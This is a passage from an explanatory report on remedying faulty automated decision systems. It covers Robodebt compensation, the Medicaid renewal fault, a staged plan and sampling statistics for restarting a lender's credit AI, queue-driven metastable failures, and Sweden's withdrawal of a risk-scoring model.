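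The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) counted about 29 tribunal decisions by May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The government did not appeal against these decisions, but it kept claiming debts based on averaging alone until November 19, 2019. It began refunds in July 2020 and had paid most of them by the end of that year.

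The first refund came eight months after the stop because the agency hadn't recorded which debts relied on averaging, and staff had to classify them by hand. Averaging leaves the same income in fortnight after fortnight, so staff began with debts where at least 90% of consecutive earnings were identical, then took those with some repetition, and finally those with none. By August 2020 they had identified 525,648 averaged debts, about 70% of all those the programme had raised.

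During the sorting, the agency kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it. It told Manthorpe that its software couldn't freeze these debts without freezing other debts the same people owed. He replied that it should have paused them all, because briefly pausing a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an unlawful one. The agency didn't write to people directly to explain what it was doing. In September 2020 it found 5,833 people who had continued to pay averaged debts through arrangements such as bank transfers.

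The lender can avoid this by storing the model version, data suppliers and decision rule with every decision. If it still can't tell which customers it wrongly charged a late fee, it should suspend that fee for all customers while it finds out.

Compensation is still being paid. In September 2022, a first settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, paid people roughly the interest on their money. A royal commission then published documents about what officials had known, and claimants challenged the settlement. Justice Beach approved another A$475 million in June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. People who had repaid money can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment that may pay more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first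 individually assessed payments for mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

The refunds went to everyone the agency could identify, but people had to register for the new compensation. About 125,000 did, according to SBS. That is fewer than a third of the people from whom the government had unlawfully claimed money. Some may have chosen not to take part, but the difference is another reason not to rely on people to come forward.

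### The Medicaid renewal fault

States must regularly check that people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, still qualify. A state must first use the data it already has to renew anyone who clearly qualifies, and may send a form only to the others. In 2023, many states' systems made this first check for whole households instead of individuals. Children can usually qualify at a higher family income than adults, so a state might have enough data to renew a child but not the parent. These systems sent the family a form and, if nobody returned it, cut off the child too.

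States had kept everyone enrolled during the pandemic, and cut-offs resumed in April 2023. On August 30, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state. Its letter, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), ordered states with the fault to pause the affected terminations and restore coverage from the day it ended. States couldn't ask people to prove that they had qualified in the meantime. If a state couldn't quickly identify which members of a household the fault had affected, it had to restore coverage for the entire household.

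The first count, three weeks later, was nearly 500,000 people in 30 states. *Medicaid*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, gives a later figure of about 420,000 people in 28 states. A 29th state corrected the fault before anyone lost coverage. Everyone who lost coverage had it back by January 2024, within five months of the letter and nine months of the first cut-offs.

This was much faster than in Michigan or Australia. States didn't need to wait for a court, because CMS could order a remedy and threaten to withhold federal money. They also didn't have to review each person's case first. Restoring whole households presumably covered some adults who no longer qualified, but that was much less serious than leaving children uninsured while staff reviewed the files. Backdated insurance can pay old medical bills, but it doesn't make up for care that was missed because a parent cancelled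 an appointment.

GAO also describes the opposite error in California, where a defect kept about 175,000 people enrolled after their coverage should have ended. Under the asymmetric rule, their past coverage would remain valid and their enrollment would end only on a future date, after proper notice.

In April 2024, some states were still checking individuals by hand because they hadn't repaired their software. They have until December 31, 2026 to comply with all the renewal rules, according to CMS's *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026*. CMS didn't make families wait for the repair, so they had their coverage back long before that deadline.

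## When and how the AI may be put back

States restored families' Medicaid coverage before repairing the software, but an AI should stay out of live decisions until someone has repaired it and shown that the repair works. The laws Perez surveyed don't set conditions for putting a system back, so the lender has to write its own, preferably before it needs them.

### Why a timer isn't enough

The software breaker's timed trial does little harm when a server has crashed, because a failed request wastes only a fraction of a second. Suppose the lender relied on it during the income fault, with a breaker that closes after five successes in a row. The next five applications arrive within about six minutes. The model replies on time to all five, so the breaker closes, even though the model used a twelfth of each applicant's income. The lender has probably refused all five applicants, two or three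 of them wrongly, and the AI goes back to refusing nearly everyone. A longer timer wouldn't help, because the income field would still be wrong when it ran out.

### A restart in six stages

| Stage | Evidence needed | Who signs | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the cause | Engineers can switch the fault on and off in a test copy | Lead engineer and risk officer | Wrong decisions that the cause doesn't explain |
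| 2. Correct it | The test copy stays sound when engineers feed it the bad data again | Lead engineer and risk officer | The correction changes decisions it shouldn't affect |
| 3. Replay past cases | The AI agrees with underwriters about as often as before the fault | Head of underwriting and risk officer | The old fault reappears, or one group does worse |
| 4. Run silently | 3,000 comparisons without a serious error | Head of underwriting and risk officer | A serious error |
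| 5. Decide a checked share | 300 live decisions without a serious error, and correct letters and payments | Review panel and compliance officer | A serious error, or a wrong letter or payment |
| 6. Widen | Two days each at 25% and 50% of new applications, with the audit total below 5 | Review panel and risk officer | The audit total reaches 5 |

If the original fault reappears, the process returns to stage 1. Moving forward requires two signatures, but any one signer may send the process back.

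Being able to switch the fault on and off matters because some faults disappear before anyone has explained them. If the data supplier changes the income field back to annual figures without telling anyone, the AI will appear to work correctly, but the supplier could change the field again next month. The correction should therefore include an intake check that holds applications when recorded incomes suddenly drop.

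In the replay, engineers run saved applications through the whole corrected path, starting at intake, without sending anything out. The best cases are those the underwriters have decided since the trip, because the faulty AI had no part in them. After two days there are 960. Engineers should see only half, or they could keep adjusting the model until it fitted every case. At the normal overturn rate of 2%, the underwriters and the AI should disagree on about ten of the 480 held back. If they disagree on 24, the rate is still 5% and the repair has probably failed.

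In silent running, the AI scores applications that nobody has decided yet, so engineers can't have fitted the model to the answers. Underwriters decide 480 of these a day without seeing the AI's answers, and someone compares their decisions with the AI's. The AI also scores each day's new applications, which tests the live data feeds. It should have no credentials for sending letters or money, so that a wrong setting can't put its answers into effect.

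Silent running can't show whether the letters, contracts and payments work. The lender therefore lets the AI decide 60 new applications a day, 5% of the total, and an underwriter decides each one independently before the letter goes out. If they disagree, the underwriter's decision stands. This takes no more staff time than deciding the 60 by hand, but it doesn't shorten the queue either.

### How many clean checks are enough

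The lender can't require 300 decisions with no disagreements, because underwriters overturn about six in 300 even when the AI is sound. It has to define a serious error, such as refusing someone who plainly qualifies or lending to someone who plainly can't repay. It should write this definition before the checks start, and a second underwriter should apply it without knowing which answer came from the AI.

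Suppose the AI makes serious errors at a rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent decisions contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an AI makes no errors in n checks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the limit is 1%. An AI with a higher error rate would get through 300 checks without an error less than one time in 20.

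That result still allows for 12 serious errors a day, which is 1% of 1,200 decisions. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or about one error a day, the lender needs 3,000 clean checks. At 60 a day these would take 50 days, and by then the lender would be reaching its 30-day legal limit. Silent running produces 480 comparisons a day, so it would take just over six days. The lender should therefore collect the 3,000 in stage 4 and use the 300 live decisions mainly to test the rest of the path. If engineers change the model in between, the count starts again.

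An AI whose true rate of serious errors is exactly 0.1% will usually fail, since it would make three on average in 3,000 decisions. If one error turns up and is unrelated to the original fault, the lender could keep checking instead of going back, but it would then need about 4,750 cases in total, with no second error, to support the 0.1% limit. Allowing this raises the risk of passing an AI with a true rate of 0.1% from 5% to about 8%.

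The formula works only if the checked cases are representative of those the AI will decide. Suppose the AI still gets 4% of self-employed applicants seriously wrong and makes no serious errors on anyone else. With 240 self-employed applicants a day, it would make nearly ten serious errors daily. If the lender checks only employees because their files are quicker to check, it could check 3,000 and find nothing. A random 300 would include about 60 self-employed people, and there is a 9% chance that all 60 decisions would be sound. To put a 1% limit on the serious error rate for self-employed applicants, the lender needs 300 clean checks from that group. It should also spread the checks over different days and data suppliers, because a fault that appears at the end of the month may not show up in 300 files from one afternoon.

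### Should the restored AI decide the held applications?

Suppose the lender takes two days to find and correct the fault, one for the replay, seven for silent running and five for the checked share. The queue grows by 720 applications a day and reaches 10,800 after these 15 days. During the four days of widening, the underwriters do 200 audits a day and have time for only 280 files a day, and about 12,700 applications are waiting when the AI takes over all new ones.

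If underwriters decide all the held applications themselves, the work will take 45 days, and many applicants will wait past the legal limit. The AI could decide them all in an hour.

But the queue has changed during the wait. People with better offers have gone elsewhere, underwriters have already taken the urgent cases, and some applicants have changed jobs or now have different credit reports. The comparisons in silent running don't fully cover such files. Deciding the whole queue at once would also remove any chance to notice a mistake partway through. If the AI got 1% of the files seriously wrong, 127 people would have the wrong answer before anyone had audited a file.

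A better plan is to let the AI's share of the queue grow with the evidence. Underwriters pick their 280 files a day at random from the held applications, leaving urgent cases at the front, and the lender compares their decisions with the AI's hidden answers. After *n* clean comparisons, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. To keep expected serious errors in the queue at or below 1.2 a day, the lender can let the AI decide

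> 0.4 × *n* held applications a day

That allows 112 on the second day, 224 on the third, and so on. The queue empties in 14 days instead of 45, and even the oldest application gets an answer within 30 days of arrival. The random order is unfair to people who applied early, but it delays them by two weeks at most.

### How a queue can outlast the fault

These calculations assume that waiting applicants don't create extra work. In computer systems, accumulated work can keep a service overloaded long after engineers have fixed the original problem. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of such cases.

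In a metastable failure, a sustaining effect keeps a system overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails (the trigger), all 3,000 reach the database. Programs that get no answer then retry, and these retries (the sustaining effect) can keep the database overloaded after the cache is working again.

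Huang and colleagues identified 21 such failures in public incident reports, though they often had to use their own judgment because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55%, engineers had to cut the load directly, for instance by dropping requests. At Twitter, a load test filled a service's queue, and the waiting jobs used so much memory that freeing it slowed everything down. After operators cut the load to more than 20% below its earlier level, the share of successful requests was still falling. It eventually levelled off, but stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service.

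Charapko (2024), who helped write the original paper, uses a hypothetical example to show why returning to normal load isn't enough for a failed system to recover. The system can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 750. Once a spike has made it fail, it keeps failing at 750 and recovers only if the load drops below 500.

Brooker (2021) thinks the original paper overstates how new the idea is, because health care and operations research already know such failures well. It is therefore reasonable to apply the idea to people waiting for loans. Suppose 5% of waiting applicants phone each day, and each call takes an underwriter ten minutes, a quarter of the time needed to decide one file. For every 80 people in the queue, underwriters then make one fewer decision a day. With 12,700 waiting, calls take about 159 of the underwriters' 280 daily slots. If only underwriters decide held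 applications, the calls increase the time needed to clear the queue from 45 days to 67.

When 22,400 applications are waiting, calls from applicants take up all 280 slots. Above that number the queue keeps growing, even though the fault has been fixed and the AI is deciding every new application. If the queue grows by 720 a day during a suspension, it reaches that length in just over a month. The lender can prevent this by having other staff answer the phones and by telling applicants honestly when to expect a decision. Cutting the audits would also free underwriters, but the lender would lose its best evidence that the AI is still sound.

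The lender's software needs protection too. If it released all the held applications at once, it would request thousands of new credit reports within minutes, and if the load slowed a credit bureau down, the software would send retries as well. An hourly limit on releases prevents this. Under the 14-day plan, the AI never has to handle more than 60 held applications an hour. The software should also return an application to the hold if one retry fails.

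*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing models and simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. The lender could apply the same methods to its own call records to find its tipping point before a queue forms.

### Pressure to restart early

While the AI is out, the lender approves about 240 loans a day instead of 600. Each $9,000 loan earns roughly $1,760 of interest, so the lender could lose about $630,000 for every day of delay if the other 360 borrowers went elsewhere. The head of lending will correctly point out this potential loss, and that 720 more people start waiting each day.

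The lender should collect evidence faster rather than accept less of it. If overtime let the underwriters compare 600 files a day in silent running, the 3,000 comparisons would take five days. The lender could also restart one product first, if that product has enough clean checks of its own.

Once a restart is under way, people find it hard to turn back. Perez cites a similar problem in aviation. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach to a runway and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases. A rule that tells staff to reverse the restart may fail for the same reason, so the software should reverse it automatically. If the audit total reaches 5 during widening, the software should cut the AI back to its previous share and then call the risk officer. The total will sometimes reach 5 by chance, but repeating two days of widening is a small setback.

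### Never restarting

The lender may do better to retire the AI if engineers can't find the cause, if the repaired version keeps failing its checks, or if a simpler method works as well. Deciding everything by hand would take 60 extra underwriters, who would add about $20 to the cost of each application. The lender can afford that because it earns $1,760 on a typical loan, but applicants would lose their ten-minute answers.

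When the lender trips the breaker, it should set a date for this choice, perhaps 60 days ahead. Without a date, the suspension can continue indefinitely, with emergency staffing and no plan to hire.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, took a model out of use in 2025 and had no plan to bring it back. The agency pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* describes the model as a machine-learning system, introduced in 2013, that gave applicants a risk score and automatically started an investigation if the score was high enough. People made the final decision on each claim, but investigations could delay payments.

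Lighthouse Reports (2024), a group of investigative journalists, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* examined the model using data on more than 6,000 people it had flagged in 2017. The model had selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education, and innocent people in these groups were more likely to come under suspicion. In 2018, the agency's supervisory body had concluded from the same data that the model didn't treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected that finding. The journalists used old data largely because the agency had refused nearly all their requests for information.

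The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cites the Lighthouse article. On September 5, the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on November 18, reasoning that the data processing IMY had meant to examine was over. It didn't rule on whether the model had been lawful.

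The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU AI Act. It saw no need to bring the model back because it now receives absence records from employers. These records are a sensible replacement because the agency can use them to check the claim itself, instead of scoring a parent's risk by their resemblance to people in past cases.

By June 2026, however, the agency was still developing its use of those records for this benefit, according to Försäkringskassan's *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026). Försäkringskassan also reports that the share of claims with errors has fallen, which it attributes to information campaigns that began in 2024. The campaigns overlapped with the model's last year in use, so the fall doesn't show how much the model had contributed.

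The agency has given up one model but still uses risk profiling. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes a risk profile, in use for sickness benefit, that compares payments with employers' pay records. A pilot project uses risk models to look for the 8% of people who, according to the agency, are responsible for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. The agency says it assesses the risk of discrimination before putting such an AI system into use. It was due to report by November 2, 2026 on whether sickness benefit needs new risk profiles.

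### What the closed inquiry left unanswered

A ruling on the withdrawn model would have helped the agency and others judge which of these newer profiles are lawful. It might also have helped the parents whom the model wrongly flagged over 12 years. David Nolan of Amnesty International told Lighthouse Reports that most people don't know an algorithm selected them, so they can hardly challenge it. When IMY closed the case, it didn't require the agency to find or inform the wrongly flagged parents.

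Closing the case had advantages. Any continuing harm from the model stopped within about two months of the inspection's start, probably much sooner than it would have with a ruling, and IMY could use its staff elsewhere. If regulators always pursued agencies that had already switched a system off, some agencies might keep their systems running and contest the case.

But European data protection law lets a regulator reprimand an organization for processing that has broken the rules, so IMY could presumably have continued its inquiry. If withdrawal reliably ends an inquiry, an institution can use a faulty model for years and switch it off when a regulator starts asking questions. A regulator could instead treat withdrawal as a reason for a lighter penalty. Before closing the case, it could require the institution to preserve the model and its records, review the cases of the people affected,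 and give notice before using anything similar.

IMY may soon face this choice again. Lund (2026) reports in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* that IMY announced an inspection of the Swedish Public Employment Service on November 5. Caseworkers there use a statistical tool to help decide which jobseekers should join a support programme, and IMY will examine whether the tool also makes automated decisions. If the service withdraws the tool before IMY reaches a conclusion, the jobseekers already assessed will still need to know whether the service treated them lawfully.
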